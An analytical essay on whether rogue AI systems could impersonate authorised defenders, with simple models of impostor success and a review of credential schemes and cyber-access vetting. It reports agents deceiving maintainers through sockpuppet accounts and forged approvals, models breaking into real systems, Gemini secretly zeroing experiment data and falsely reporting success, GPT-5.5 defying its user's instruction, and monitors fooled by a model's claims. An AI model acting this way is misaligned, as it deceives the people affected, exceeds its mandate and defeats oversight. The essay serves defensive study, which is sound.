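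### Whether police or companies should decide

The proposed Kelsey Smith Act would take the decision away from companies by requiring carriers to give police a phone's location in an emergency. In support, the House committee argued that officers have the skills to judge what counts as an emergency, and Smith pointed out that nobody trains customer service staff to the same standard. By 2016, 22 states had passed similar laws, and she said that none had reported any misuse by officers. That is encouraging, but misuse seldom comes to light unless someone looks for it.

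The American Civil Liberties Union opposed the federal bill, and *Written Testimony of Nathan Freed Wessler* (Wessler, 2016) called the ability to refuse "an important safety valve" against both impostors and real officers who have no emergency. In one example, police in Anderson, California, pressed a person seeking a restraining order into saying she had been held captive, then used the story to obtain the supposed kidnapper's location. In another, a Texas officer could not say whose life he had thought was in danger. The Justice Department's inspector general also found in 2010 that the FBI had repeatedly claimed emergencies that did not exist.

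Wessler argued that the voluntary system already worked, since AT&T and Verizon had processed more than 81,000 emergency requests in 2015. But a system can process that many requests, and usually work, and still have a few disastrous delays.

The two sides disagree mostly about authorisation. The police have the better case in the first hour, because a reviewer at the phone company knows only what the officer has said and can't independently assess a kidnapping. The company can still authenticate the request by finding out whether the department sent it.

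The latest version of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Kelsey Smith Act* (2026), would require disclosure "without delay" once an officer asserts an emergency and has obtained, or made reasonable efforts to obtain, consent from the customer or next of kin. It covers only real officers on official duty, so a company could argue that it may first confirm the request, but the bill allows no time for this. Allowing a few minutes for a callback would give the police most of what they want while keeping much of the protection against impostors, and courts could deal with dishonest officers afterwards.

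### Disclosure in stages

A company can also release the minimum first. The 2026 bill covers a phone's location and excludes the contents of messages. Suppose the location alone provides 90 of the 100 points of benefit if the request is real, and 10 of the 25 points of harm if it is fake. The remaining data then accounts for 10 points of benefit and 15 of harm. The reviewer should release the location if p, the chance of a fake, is below 90 per cent, and the rest only if p is below 40 per cent. A reviewer who puts p at 60 per cent would send the location and hold the rest until someone confirmed the request.

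This works less well when the most useful fact is also the most dangerous to disclose. Police may need a home address to reach someone who has threatened suicide from an anonymous account, but a home address is also what many impostors want. For a person hiding from a violent partner, the phone's location may be the most dangerous information on file.

An Arizona House of Representatives bill, *missing children; emergency information requests* (2026), would let a parent with custody obtain a missing child's last location and account details by swearing an affidavit. Companies would have two hours to respond. The bill excludes message contents and would make a false affidavit a crime. However, a violent parent who had lost custody might still lie to find a child, and a company would find it harder to verify custody than to confirm a police request by calling the station.

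Checking afterwards does not slow the search. Wessler wanted police to seek a judge's approval after each emergency disclosure, and an earlier version of the Kelsey Smith Act required them to ask within 48 hours. Colorado set the same deadline, while California and Indiana allowed about three days. Such a rule mainly deters real officers from inventing emergencies. An impostor would have no court filing to show, so the rule could also expose the fraud in time to warn other companies about the stolen account.

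But that depends on real officers filing their papers. Riverside's undersheriff admitted that police too often failed to send the documents they had promised. If many genuine requests lack a follow-up, a missing one is only weak evidence that a request was fake.

Notifying the customer lets someone who often knows whether there was an emergency check the claim. A person who was at home all weekend can tell the company that she was not missing. She can also warn the local police about a possible false report, which matters if the impostor wants her address for swatting. Apple already notifies customers about requests for their account data unless the law forbids it, with exceptions for cases such as child endangerment or a risk of injury. In a real emergency, immediate notice might alert a kidnapper who has the victim's phone, so a company would have to wait until the danger had passed. By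 then an impostor would have had the address for days, but the customer would still learn that she should take precautions.

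## Whether a rogue AI system could pass as an authorised defender

An **authorised defender** is a person, organisation or AI system with a lawful mandate to protect others, for example by investigating attacks. A **rogue AI system** operates outside the control of its developers and lawful operators and pursues goals they have not approved. Both would want much the same things from institutions, such as customer records, computing power, money and access to other people's networks. Some people expect defenders to get these things far more easily, because they can simply ask.

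### Why legitimacy might favour defenders

The argument has four premises:

1. Attack and defence on a large scale both take data, computing power, money and access, most of which companies, banks and governments control.
2. Institutions usually cooperate when a lawful defender asks.
3. They won't knowingly cooperate with a rogue AI system, so it has to steal what it needs or buy it.
4. Stealing and buying are slower and costlier than asking, and more likely to attract attention.

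If all four hold, a defender should beat a rogue system of equal ability, and perhaps a somewhat more capable one, because the defender has more resources.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in exactly this form, but close versions are common in online debates about AI risk. Some people compare defensive AI systems to a police force whose jurisdiction covers only other AI systems. Others say that a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals people don't want it to have, would face AI-backed governments and firms that nearly all want to keep existing property rights. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* more cautiously considers whether defensive AI could give defenders a decisive advantage in important areas, and suggests that the world would then depend less on measures that are hard to negotiate, such as pauses in AI development.

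Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, discusses a related idea he calls the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that people with aligned AI can copy whatever a misaligned AI might do to gain influence, and do about as well from the same resources. If they start with 99 per cent of the world's resources, they should end up with roughly 99 per cent of the influence. The name comes from a proof about symmetrical games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a winning strategy in such a game, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

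A rogue AI system could impersonate an authorised defender and openly ask for help. This counts against the part of the legitimacy argument which holds that only defenders can use that strategy.

Critics of Christiano's assumption doubt that the copying works equally well in both directions. For instance, an AI that defers to its users has to accept their mistakes, while a misaligned one does not. Similarly, a lawful defender may have to wait for an official's approval while its opponent proceeds with the attack.

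*What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) attacks the second premise more directly. Byrnes argues that even powerful, well-meaning artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AI systems with broadly human-like or greater abilities, would in many scenarios fail to stop bad ones, partly because people wouldn't trust them and partly because they would lack resources. If he is right, an AI defender may not get much help even with a lawful mandate.

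### An institution sees only the evidence

The third premise depends on the word "knowingly". A bank could unknowingly help a rogue AI system by sending it customer records in the belief that it is a national cybersecurity agency. The system needs only the evidence of authority, and criminals have advertised some of that evidence, such as access to a US police email account, for about $1,000.

The system could also hide that it is an AI and write as a human detective, as human impostors already do. Posing as an official AI defender would make a wrong seal or an odd procedure harder to spot, because few reviewers know what a genuine request from one looks like. But people obey police officers partly out of habit and have no such habit with an unfamiliar AI system, so a rogue system would probably do better as a detective at first.

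Security work is unusually good cover because genuine defenders do many of the same things as attackers. Companies hire testers to break into their networks, which would be a crime without permission. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who told Anthropic's Claude that they were doing legitimate security testing, and used it to help break into real organisations.

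In that case, people posed as authorised defenders and the AI was deceived. This shows that the pretence can get cooperation from a capable AI model, which matters more as institutions let AI handle incoming requests. It is weak evidence that the pretence would work on human reviewers, who can telephone the organisation that supposedly ordered the test. Because the attackers supplied the pretence, the case also gives no evidence that an AI would think of it for itself.

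### What impostors have trouble getting

People who think legitimacy favours defenders can reply that institutions give impostors only small things. The known cases mostly fit this claim. Apple, Meta and Discord, for example, gave out only basic account details. No published case describes an impostor who talked a company into providing a permanent feed of customer data or a large share of a data centre. Requests on that scale involve lawyers and senior managers, one of whom eventually asks for a contract or a court order. Even the $120 million that Rimasauskas helped take from Google and Facebook would cover only a small fraction of a leading AI developer's spending on computing power.

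However, even a small request can be very useful to an attacker. A rogue system might want only the home address of an engineer who could shut it down, or a one-day suspension of the account a defender uses to search for it. Small requests also add up. The Arup employee made 15 transfers, and Revolut reportedly gave away the records of about 680 people. Impersonation is therefore a poor way for a rogue system to match a state's resources, but the system could do serious harm with far fewer.

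Another reply is that an AI system can't testify in court or sign a contract in its own name. A real agency can send an officer to swear that an investigation exists, and the officer can go to prison for lying. An institution with doubts could therefore insist on seeing a judge's order before cooperating.

Most cooperation doesn't involve a judge. US law lets companies answer emergency data requests without a court order, and nobody needs one to pay an invoice. A rogue system could also act through people and companies that have the legal standing it lacks. Rimasauskas lawfully registered a company called Quanta Computer, and a rogue system might hire a lawyer who never learns who the client is. But every helper is another person who may become suspicious and go to the police.

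An AI's lack of legal standing may make impersonation more attractive. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that today's law would trap humans and misaligned AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by trying to disempower the other permanently, whatever the other does. Their argument is about conflict in general, but it extends to impersonation, because an AI that institutions would refuse to deal with under its own name loses nothing by using someone else's.

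Impostors also find it hard to sustain a relationship. A bank that works with a real investigator for several years sees arrests, trials and sometimes recovered money, none of which a fake investigation produces. Months of polite emails are a poor test of whether an investigator is real, as the Revolut case suggests, especially now that AI can write them easily. Results are a better test, but only if somebody at the bank goes back to check.

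Legitimacy therefore seems to give defenders a large advantage where cooperation is large-scale, slow and open to challenge, but a much smaller one where a single employee can grant a request in an afternoon.

### How many requests succeed before lockout

Repetition is a more serious problem for impostors. Each request is another chance for someone to telephone the real agency, which can then have the credential revoked. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s and leads to revocation with probability d. The impostor makes 1/d attempts on average before being locked out, and a share s of them succeed, so the expected number of successes is

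s/d.

If s is 0.7, this comes to 14 when d is 0.05 and about 2.3 when d is 0.3. The last attempt counts too, because a company often discovers a fraud only after it has sent the data. The formula still works if failed attempts are more likely than successful ones to cause revocation, as long as s and d are averages over all attempts.

Halving s and doubling d have the same effect on the total. Doubling d is often easier, because a company can call the agency the next morning about every request it granted overnight, without delaying the response to a genuine emergency.

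But revocation does little to prevent the first success. If success and revocation are independent, the chance of at least one success before lockout is

s/(s + (1 − s)d),

which is about 98 per cent when d is 0.05 and still 89 per cent when d is 0.3. If a single success does the damage, the institution has to lower s.

The model also shows that a real defender has an advantage because its credentials last longer. Suppose a forgery is so good that institutions cannot tell the two parties apart when a request arrives, and honour 70 per cent of requests from each. The impostor, with d at 0.05, gets 14 requests through. If the real defender loses its credentials only through rare mistakes, say once in 1,000 requests, it gets 700 through, 50 times as many.

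An impostor can shrink that advantage by using many identities. If nobody connects them, a hundred stolen mailboxes produce 100 times as many successes as one, or about 233 at the higher value of d. At $1,000 a mailbox, each success costs about $430. Identities that carry no authority are cheaper. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) mentions that Moltbook, a social network restricted to AI agents, had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of opening. A police mailbox is harder to get than a Moltbook account, so the supply of stolen credentials probably limits an impostor more than the effort of running them.

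Whether institutions warn one another matters just as much. Suppose an impostor can use one identity at 50 companies. If each company has to discover the fraud for itself, the impostor gets 50 separate runs of s/d, but only one if the first company to discover it warns the others and they act on the warning.

| Situation, with s = 0.7 | Expected successes, d = 0.05 | Expected successes, d = 0.3 |
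|---|---|---|
| One identity, companies share warnings | 14 | 2.3 |
| One identity, 50 companies share nothing | 700 | 117 |
| 100 identities that nobody connects, companies share warnings | 1,400 | 233 |
| 100 identities used in turn, and one exposure reveals them all | 14 | 2.3 |
| 100 identities that each send one request at the same moment | 70 | 70 |

In practice, exposing one identity might reveal others, for example because they used the same device or bank account. If each exposure reveals a tenth of the remaining identities, an impostor who starts with 100 could use only about 23 of them. At the higher d, the impostor would succeed roughly 54 times instead of 233.

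The last row of the table is the most difficult for defenders. If all the requests go out together, no warning arrives in time, and software can send 100 emails at once much more easily than a human fraudster can manage 100 conversations. The remedy is for companies to delay any request that can safely wait, so that the first one to telephone an agency has time to warn the rest.

All these values are illustrative. Nobody has measured s or d for requests to institutions, and neither would stay fixed, because an impostor learns from refusals and large requests attract more scrutiny. However, AI agents might realistically pool their credentials. Scientific American reports that OpenAI agents involved in a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had used one of OpenAI's internal systems as a message board for several weeks to exchange credentials, attack methods and assignments.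 OpenAI later rebuilt the system and revoked the credentials.

### What AI agents have done on their own initiative

No public report seems to describe an AI system posing as a police officer or other official without a person telling it to. In the closest case, an agent invented private individuals during tests in July 2026 by AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 attempts by AI agents at simulated hacking exercises. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. In 10 of the attempts, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

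In the most serious sequence, an agent running Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that a real developer's open-source software would lead it to its target. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the agent had seen the domain of the developer's email address in its test environment. It submitted a change containing malicious code and then tried to get the change approved.

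*Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) reproduces part of AISI's technical account. The agent emailed the project's maintainers under made-up names. When someone warned that the change contained malware, a second account that the agent controlled said it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. The agent's reasoning shows that it planned to post this a few minutes after its own denial, so that the support would look independent. Its main account then thanked the second for checking the code. The agent supplied this reassurance itself, whereas in Portland and Köpenick it came from people who did not know they had been deceived.

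The agent also left a fake automated message, meant for other AI agents, saying that the change had been approved and was waiting for someone to merge it. The message is the closest the case comes to forged authority, because it imitated a decision that only the project could make. The maintainer rejected the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

The case shows that an AI agent can come up with impersonation on its own as a means to an end. AISI had not told it to deceive anyone, but had told it to solve a hacking exercise without telling it to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the exercise look impossible by the intended route. The agent was still pursuing the goal AISI had set, and it is unclear how far it understood that the people were real. None of its characters claimed a legal mandate.

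An agent that can pose as an invented software engineer could presumably pose as an invented detective with little extra technical skill. We don't know whether an agent would do so unprompted. Its training may or may not make it treat impersonating the police as more serious than inventing a colleague.

A separate set of incidents at Anthropic is weaker evidence of impersonation. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had got into the live systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident in September and reported that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts had found no others as serious. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic found that the models had been reckless and explained away evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt to hide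 their actions and no goals beyond the exercise. It describes nothing like an agent posing as an official.

In one of the incidents, ordinary identity checks delayed an AI agent but didn't stop it. Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, under a name it expected its target to install. It settled on this plan within about 70 actions but didn't publish until around its 1,400th, largely because it needed an email address. It looked for a phone number to register one, and for cryptocurrency to pay for the number, before finding a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked.

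PyPI removed the package within an hour. By then 15 outside systems had installed it, probably all of them scanners run by security companies. One had leaked credentials, which Claude used to get into that company's database. When the session ended, Claude was preparing another package. The sign-up checks delayed Claude for most of its session, but neither they nor the removal kept it out of the database.

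### When the authority is genuine

The Anthropic incidents are better evidence about a different danger, that an AI system with real authority may exceed it. **Delegated authority** is power that one party gives another to act within stated limits. An AI system can misuse this authority without impersonating anyone.

Suppose a government agency runs an AI system that traces stolen money and may ask banks for records in open cases. The system asks a bank for the records of a journalist unconnected to any case. The request comes from the right account, in the usual format, with a valid signature. If the bank telephones the agency, an official will confirm that the system is theirs. Because nobody is looking for an impostor, such requests might succeed 98 per cent of the time and lead to the system's authority being revoked only once in 200 attempts. The ratio of successes to revocations, s/d,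 would then be 196.

The system might not recognise that it had exceeded its authority. In one of the four incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly worked out that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise covered the company because it was reachable from the exercise network and had the same name as the fictional target. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the transcript with added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. It could apparently take authorisation into account, but it almost never raised the question itself.

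An agency that tells an AI the limits of its mandate at the start of a long investigation would probably have to repeat them. Anthropic also re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. With one, it stopped at once in 90 per cent of cases when the reminder came just before its next action, but in only 40 per cent when three turns of its own work came in between.

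A system might also break its limits deliberately and hide it. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put AI models into simulated jobs to look for such behaviour. In one simulation, the model was the main research agent on a project at an AI company and had broad access to the project's files. The project lead had overruled its objection to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11. In one of those runs, it replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported that everything had completed successfully.

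The other 11 models concealed interference in only one of 220 runs, although most of them sometimes intervened openly. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro said in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. The simulation therefore shows that concealed misuse is possible, but its rates don't estimate how often this would happen in ordinary work. Gemini admitted replacing the data when the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved version, so asking about a specific action may reveal what a routine summary leaves out.

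In another simulation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was working on the laptop of a startup founder who was misleading his investors about their final payout. In one run, it passed facts from his files to a lawyer and, after he told it to take no further action, warned the investors not to rely on his figures. Many people would sympathise with the agent, but the founder had given it access to do his work, and it used that access for something he had forbidden. Institutions would face a similar problem with a defender that exceeded its mandate in a good cause, because they could not tell from its request whether the cause was good.

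The recipient of a request sees only the request, but the AI system's operator can usually see everything the system did. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gives some reason to think operators could catch a rogue system. It catalogues 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone to some degree, and in five its steps might have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

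The catalogue can include only incidents that somebody noticed, and monitoring can fail even when the logs are complete. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model insisted that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this. An agency that relied on such a monitor might tell a bank in good faith that its system was behaving properly when it was not.

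### False reports about the real defender

A rogue AI system might gain more by making institutions distrust the authorised defender than by winning their trust itself. It could report that someone had stolen the defender's credentials, or that the defender had gone rogue. Swatters do something similar when they make false reports that lead armed police to treat an innocent person as a threat.

In the AISI incident, the warning about the malicious code came from Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas who had no connection with AISI. He told Reuters (2026) that the replies from the agent's two accounts made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. The agent had also altered the malicious code to make it look harmless. Demir ran the original in an isolated environment, asked Claude to help him assess it, and then stood by his warning. He won the argument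 because anyone could examine the code. An outsider would find it much harder to settle a dispute about whether an agency's secret investigation is genuine.

Lynch and colleagues mention another case, in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library, rejected an AI agent's contribution. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Both agents tried to damage the credibility of a person who stood in their way, but neither asked an institution to revoke anybody's credentials.

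In the model, a rogue system can use false reports to raise the real defender's d, the chance that it loses its credentials on any given request, even if the rogue system obtains no records itself. A defender that gets 95 per cent of its requests honoured, and has a d of one in 1,000, can expect 950 successes before it is locked out. If false reports raise d to one in 20, it can expect 19.

Shared warnings make such an attack more effective, since one false report could shut the defender out of every company in the network. Suppose one in 1,000 of the 18,000 US police agencies has a compromised account, and that people report 90 per cent of those agencies and falsely report 1 per cent of the others. That would produce about 16 correct reports and 180 false ones, so revoking every reported account would mostly cut off police whose accounts were not compromised.

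A warning asks an institution to refuse someone, so the institution has the same reasons as with any other request to ask who sent it and how the sender knows. A company warned about an agency can hold that agency's new requests for an hour while it calls a number it already has for the agency. This does little harm if most of those requests can wait. If they can't, a rogue system that sends a false warning may achieve its aim through the delay alone.

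A detective accused of being an impostor can answer the accusation by proving that he works for the police. Proof of identity can't clear an AI defender accused of going rogue, because a system that was misusing its authority could also prove that it belonged to the agency. Someone would have to compare what the system had done with what it was allowed to do.

The defender also needs some way to appeal, and impostors will try to use it too. GitHub, the code-sharing site where the AISI agent had created its accounts, suspended one of them after the agent had set up several malicious projects. SC Media reports that the agent then appealed the suspension.

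## How an AI defender could prove its authority

An AI system with a real mandate needs a way to prove it that an impostor can't easily copy. An institution that receives a request from such a system has four questions to answer before it cooperates:

1. Which system is asking?
2. Who operates it?
3. What has the operator authorised it to do?
4. Is that authority still valid?

A police email address gives some evidence about the operator but none about the other three questions. Researchers have proposed credentials that would answer all four, mostly by extending the technology people already use to log in to websites.

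### A request to suspend a server

Suppose ransomware has hit several hospitals, and a national cybersecurity agency has assigned an AI incident responder. The responder traces the attackers' commands to a server rented from a cloud company, and asks the company to suspend the server for 12 hours. Suppose also that the country's law lets an agency officer order a suspension of up to 24 hours, and that anything longer needs a judge.

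The credential below mostly follows *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), which proposes three linked digital documents, or tokens. The first identifies the person who delegates authority, and the second identifies the AI agent. The third is a delegation token, which the person signs and which sets out what the agent may do. It refers to the other two, for example by their hashes, so nobody can attach the permission to a different agent.

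| Part of the credential | Contents in this example |
|---|---|
| System | Incident responder, copy 0417, with its model and version |
| Operator | The agency, and the duty officer who signed |
| Permitted action | Suspend a server, but not read, copy or delete what is on it |
| Limits | 24 hours per suspension, five suspensions in total |
| Validity | Eight hours from 14:00 |
| Revocation | The address of the agency's status service |

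When the request arrives, the cloud company's software goes through five steps:

1. It checks the signatures. The agency registered its public key with the company months ago, so the company can confirm that the officer belongs to the agency and signed the delegation. The responder has signed the request with its own private key, which a thief who had copied only the delegation could not have done.
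2. It compares the request with the limits. A 12-hour suspension is within them. A request for a copy of the disk would fail here.
3. It looks for approval of this particular suspension. The officer approved it at 15:02, and her signature covers the server's number and the 12 hours. For a three-day suspension, the agency would have to attach a judge's signed order.
4. It asks the status service whether the agency has revoked any of the credentials and whether any of the five suspensions are left. The service reserves one.
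5. It suspends the server, records the request and the result of each check in a log, and sends the agency a receipt.

The agency can compare the receipt with its own records. If it gets a receipt for a request it never made, it knows within minutes that someone has stolen a key.

The officer has to approve each suspension because the responder's job is hard to define in advance. South and colleagues distinguish limiting an agent to a task, such as "stop the attack", from limiting it to certain resources, such as a list of folders it may open. They would rely mainly on resource limits, because ordinary software can enforce them even if someone has tricked the agent. But nobody can list the attackers' servers before the responder has found them, and permission to suspend "any server involved in the attack" would let the responder decide what counts as involved.

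Human approval has its own weakness, which South and colleagues call prompt fatigue. An officer who gets 200 requests in a shift will probably approve most of them without reading them properly.

The limit of five suspensions also restricts a thief. In the model from the previous section, an impostor whose requests succeed 70 per cent of the time (s) and lead to revocation 5 per cent of the time (d) gets 14 requests through on average. If the credential allows only N requests, the expected number is

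s(1 − (1 − d)^N)/d,

which is about 3.2 when N is 5. This works only if all cloud companies draw on the same count. If 50 companies each kept their own, a thief could send 250 requests. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that reserves part of an agent's total allowance before issuing a credential that works once. The limit should therefore hold even if the thief sends every request at the same moment, too fast for companies to warn one another.

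None of these checks establishes that the server is attacking hospitals. The responder may have misread the evidence and the officer may have accepted that misreading, so the customer who rents the server also needs a way to complain.

### What exists and what is only proposed

The idea of giving AI systems their own identifiers goes back at least to *IDs for AI Systems* by Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024). They propose an identifier for each instance, roughly one conversation or one running copy, because two copies of the same model can behave differently if their users give them different instructions or an attacker hijacks one. Each identifier would come with information such as documentation of the system, a record of past incidents, and links to any instances that created this one or that it created.

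Chan and colleagues describe three attacks that such an ID must withstand. Encrypted connections and digital signatures guard against someone altering the ID on its way to the recipient or forging one in another issuer's name. Cryptographically binding the ID to what the instance sends guards against someone attaching a genuine ID to a different instance. The recipient still has to trust whoever issued the ID.

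A small version exists for scientific publishing. *AICID* (2026) describes a working prototype that gives AI contributors to research a permanent number and a public profile listing the model and the human operator. But the minimum record contains no cryptographic key, so anyone could quote another system's number. Chan and colleagues make the same criticism of ORCID, the equivalent for human researchers. A number like this helps with record-keeping but would be useless to the cloud company.

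The delegation proposal has a better foundation because it extends two standards that millions of websites already use. OAuth 2.0 lets someone give a calendar app access to their airline bookings without handing over a password, and OpenID Connect adds information about who the user is. South and colleagues proposed the delegation token for AI agents as an addition to these standards.

In October 2025 the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper by South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues. According to Identity Week's *OpenID Foundation whitepaper exposes critical AI agent security gaps*, the paper found that current standards don't cope with agents that work independently across several companies or share permissions in complicated ways. The paper lists trust between organisations and recursive delegation, in which one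 agent passes part of its job to another, among the unsolved problems. If the incident responder started ten helper agents, the cloud company would need to know that none of them had more authority than the responder, and that revoking the responder's authority would stop all ten.

NIST, the US standards institute, is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 it released a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST wants to build a demonstration from commercially available products and turn the results into a practical guide, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's November NIST talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The project concerns agents inside businesses, where one employer controls both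 the agent and the systems it uses. The case of an agency's responder and a cloud company is harder because they have no common employer.

Proof of authority seems to be further along in shopping. *Provable Authority* describes payment protocols from Google, from OpenAI with Stripe, and from Visa. In Google's version, the user signs a mandate tied to the contents of a particular purchase, and the protocol returns a receipt. The server example needs much the same things, but while merchants have a commercial reason to build them, cloud companies have little reason to make it easier for governments to cut off their customers.

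As of December 2026, a cloud company could build most of the five steps from existing parts, but there seems to be no common standard that a foreign agency's AI system could use to contact the company. So the company and the agency would have to agree on the arrangement beforehand.

### When the AI company has to recognise the defender

AI companies already face a version of this problem with their own customers. Their strongest models can find and exploit flaws in software, which is as useful to people attacking a network as to those defending it. The companies therefore restrict these abilities to defenders they have vetted. This vetting is already in use, though it mostly covers people and organisations rather than AI systems.

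Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) began on 7 April with 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic gave them Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release generally, to find and fix flaws in their own systems. In effect, Anthropic picked its defenders by invitation. This is a strong check because it is hard to pose as Apple in a months-long partnership, but it doesn't extend to thousands of smaller organisations.

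In October, Anthropic opened applications for three levels of access. Its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the conditions. Existing Glasswing members move to the highest level.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main evidence | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID, business registration for organisations, a description of the work | No default limit | Two days |
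| Red Team | Organisations | Also proof of a testing record or an established security programme | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Organisations | Also permission to test critical systems, and a need that the Red Team tier doesn't meet | 25 | None |

With the owner's permission, a red team attacks systems to find their weaknesses. A professional red-team firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. In-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews every application for the Specialized tier together with the US government.

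Anthropic prefers evidence that it can look up in a public register or on the issuer's page, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough. This works like a callback, because the confirmation comes from somewhere the applicant doesn't control. The security requirements are weaker proof, because applicants attest to measures such as background checks and controlled devices, and an impostor could do the same. Anthropic's software does enforce some of the rules, such as the limits on access keys.

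OpenAI's equivalent began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber, with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It is now called Daybreak. The Blue tier is for defensive work and open to individuals who pass an identity check and log in with a physical security key. The Red tier covers authorised attacks and gives access to specialised models. It is generally available only to organisations, after what OpenAI describes as stronger verification.

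SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports an OpenAI test of how often its models complete requests for advanced hacking tasks. The ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent, Daybreak Blue 2 per cent, and the specialised model in Daybreak Red 95 per cent. An impostor who got into the Blue tier would therefore gain little help with those tasks, so OpenAI can use a quick check there and save the slow one for Red. The same reasoning supports releasing a phone's location before the rest of a customer's data.

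AI companies also have an advantage over a bank or phone company that answers a data request, because they can watch what the defender does next. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse, and it can withdraw access if it finds any. Withdrawing access stops further use, but an impostor would still know any software flaws the model had already found.

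### Known failures

The most serious published failure happened on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Members of a private Discord chat got access to the model, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from another company, Mercor. The group had reportedly not used the model for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

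The group went around the eligibility checks, so stricter checks on applicants would not have helped. David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. If each of 2,000 people had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking access, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 86 per cent. Limits on the number of users, like those in Anthropic's higher tiers, reduce this risk. With 25 people, the chance falls to about 2.5 per cent for each organisation, although the combined risk across many such organisations would still be considerable.

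OpenAI says it found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked their holders to apply again. Its explanation doesn't give the number of accounts or make clear whether the fault had let in people who should have failed. Either way, the genuine defenders among the account holders lost access through no fault of their own, with no guarantee of getting it back.

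There is also some evidence that legitimate applicants are wrongly refused. In a forum post, *“Trusted Access for Cyber” Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reports being rejected by OpenAI after passing its identity check, although Anthropic had approved the same person at once. Support staff said they couldn't escalate the case. One anonymous account is weak evidence of how common this is, but OpenAI's own instructions confirm that support staff can't override a verification decision.

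Neither company has published how many impostors it has caught or how many genuine defenders it has rejected. OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect the checks to prevent all misuse.

### Trusting the system that holds the credential

If the incident responder started pursuing goals of its own, its credential would still be valid. A credential can limit the damage, since the one in the example doesn't let the responder read or delete anything. But the responder could suspend five of the hospitals' own servers if it persuaded the officer that the attackers controlled them.

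Chan and colleagues suggest adding evidence about behaviour to an agent's ID. A trusted outsider could inspect the agent's history while it is running and add a certificate if there are no signs that someone has hijacked it. This would make hijacking easier to detect, because it often leaves malicious instructions in the text the agent has read. A system that hides its intentions might leave no comparable evidence. The inspector would also see everything the agent had handled, which an agency investigating a crime may not be able to permit.

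Holders can also lend their credentials. Chan and colleagues compare this with an adult buying alcohol for a minor, where the seller checks a genuine ID but the minor gets the drink. An approved security firm could do the same by running a prohibited customer's requests through its own account. Both AI companies forbid unapproved resale, but they would have to detect it from how the account is used.

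### Stolen keys

Expiry can stop a thief even if nobody revokes the stolen key. Anthropic's Defense tier currently requires organisations to replace their software's keys at least every seven days. If nobody notices the theft, a thief who copies such a key at a random moment can use it for three and a half days on average, and seven at most. The eight-hour credential in the server example would reduce the average to four hours. From 15 December, Anthropic will stop allowing static or long-lived keys in this tier.

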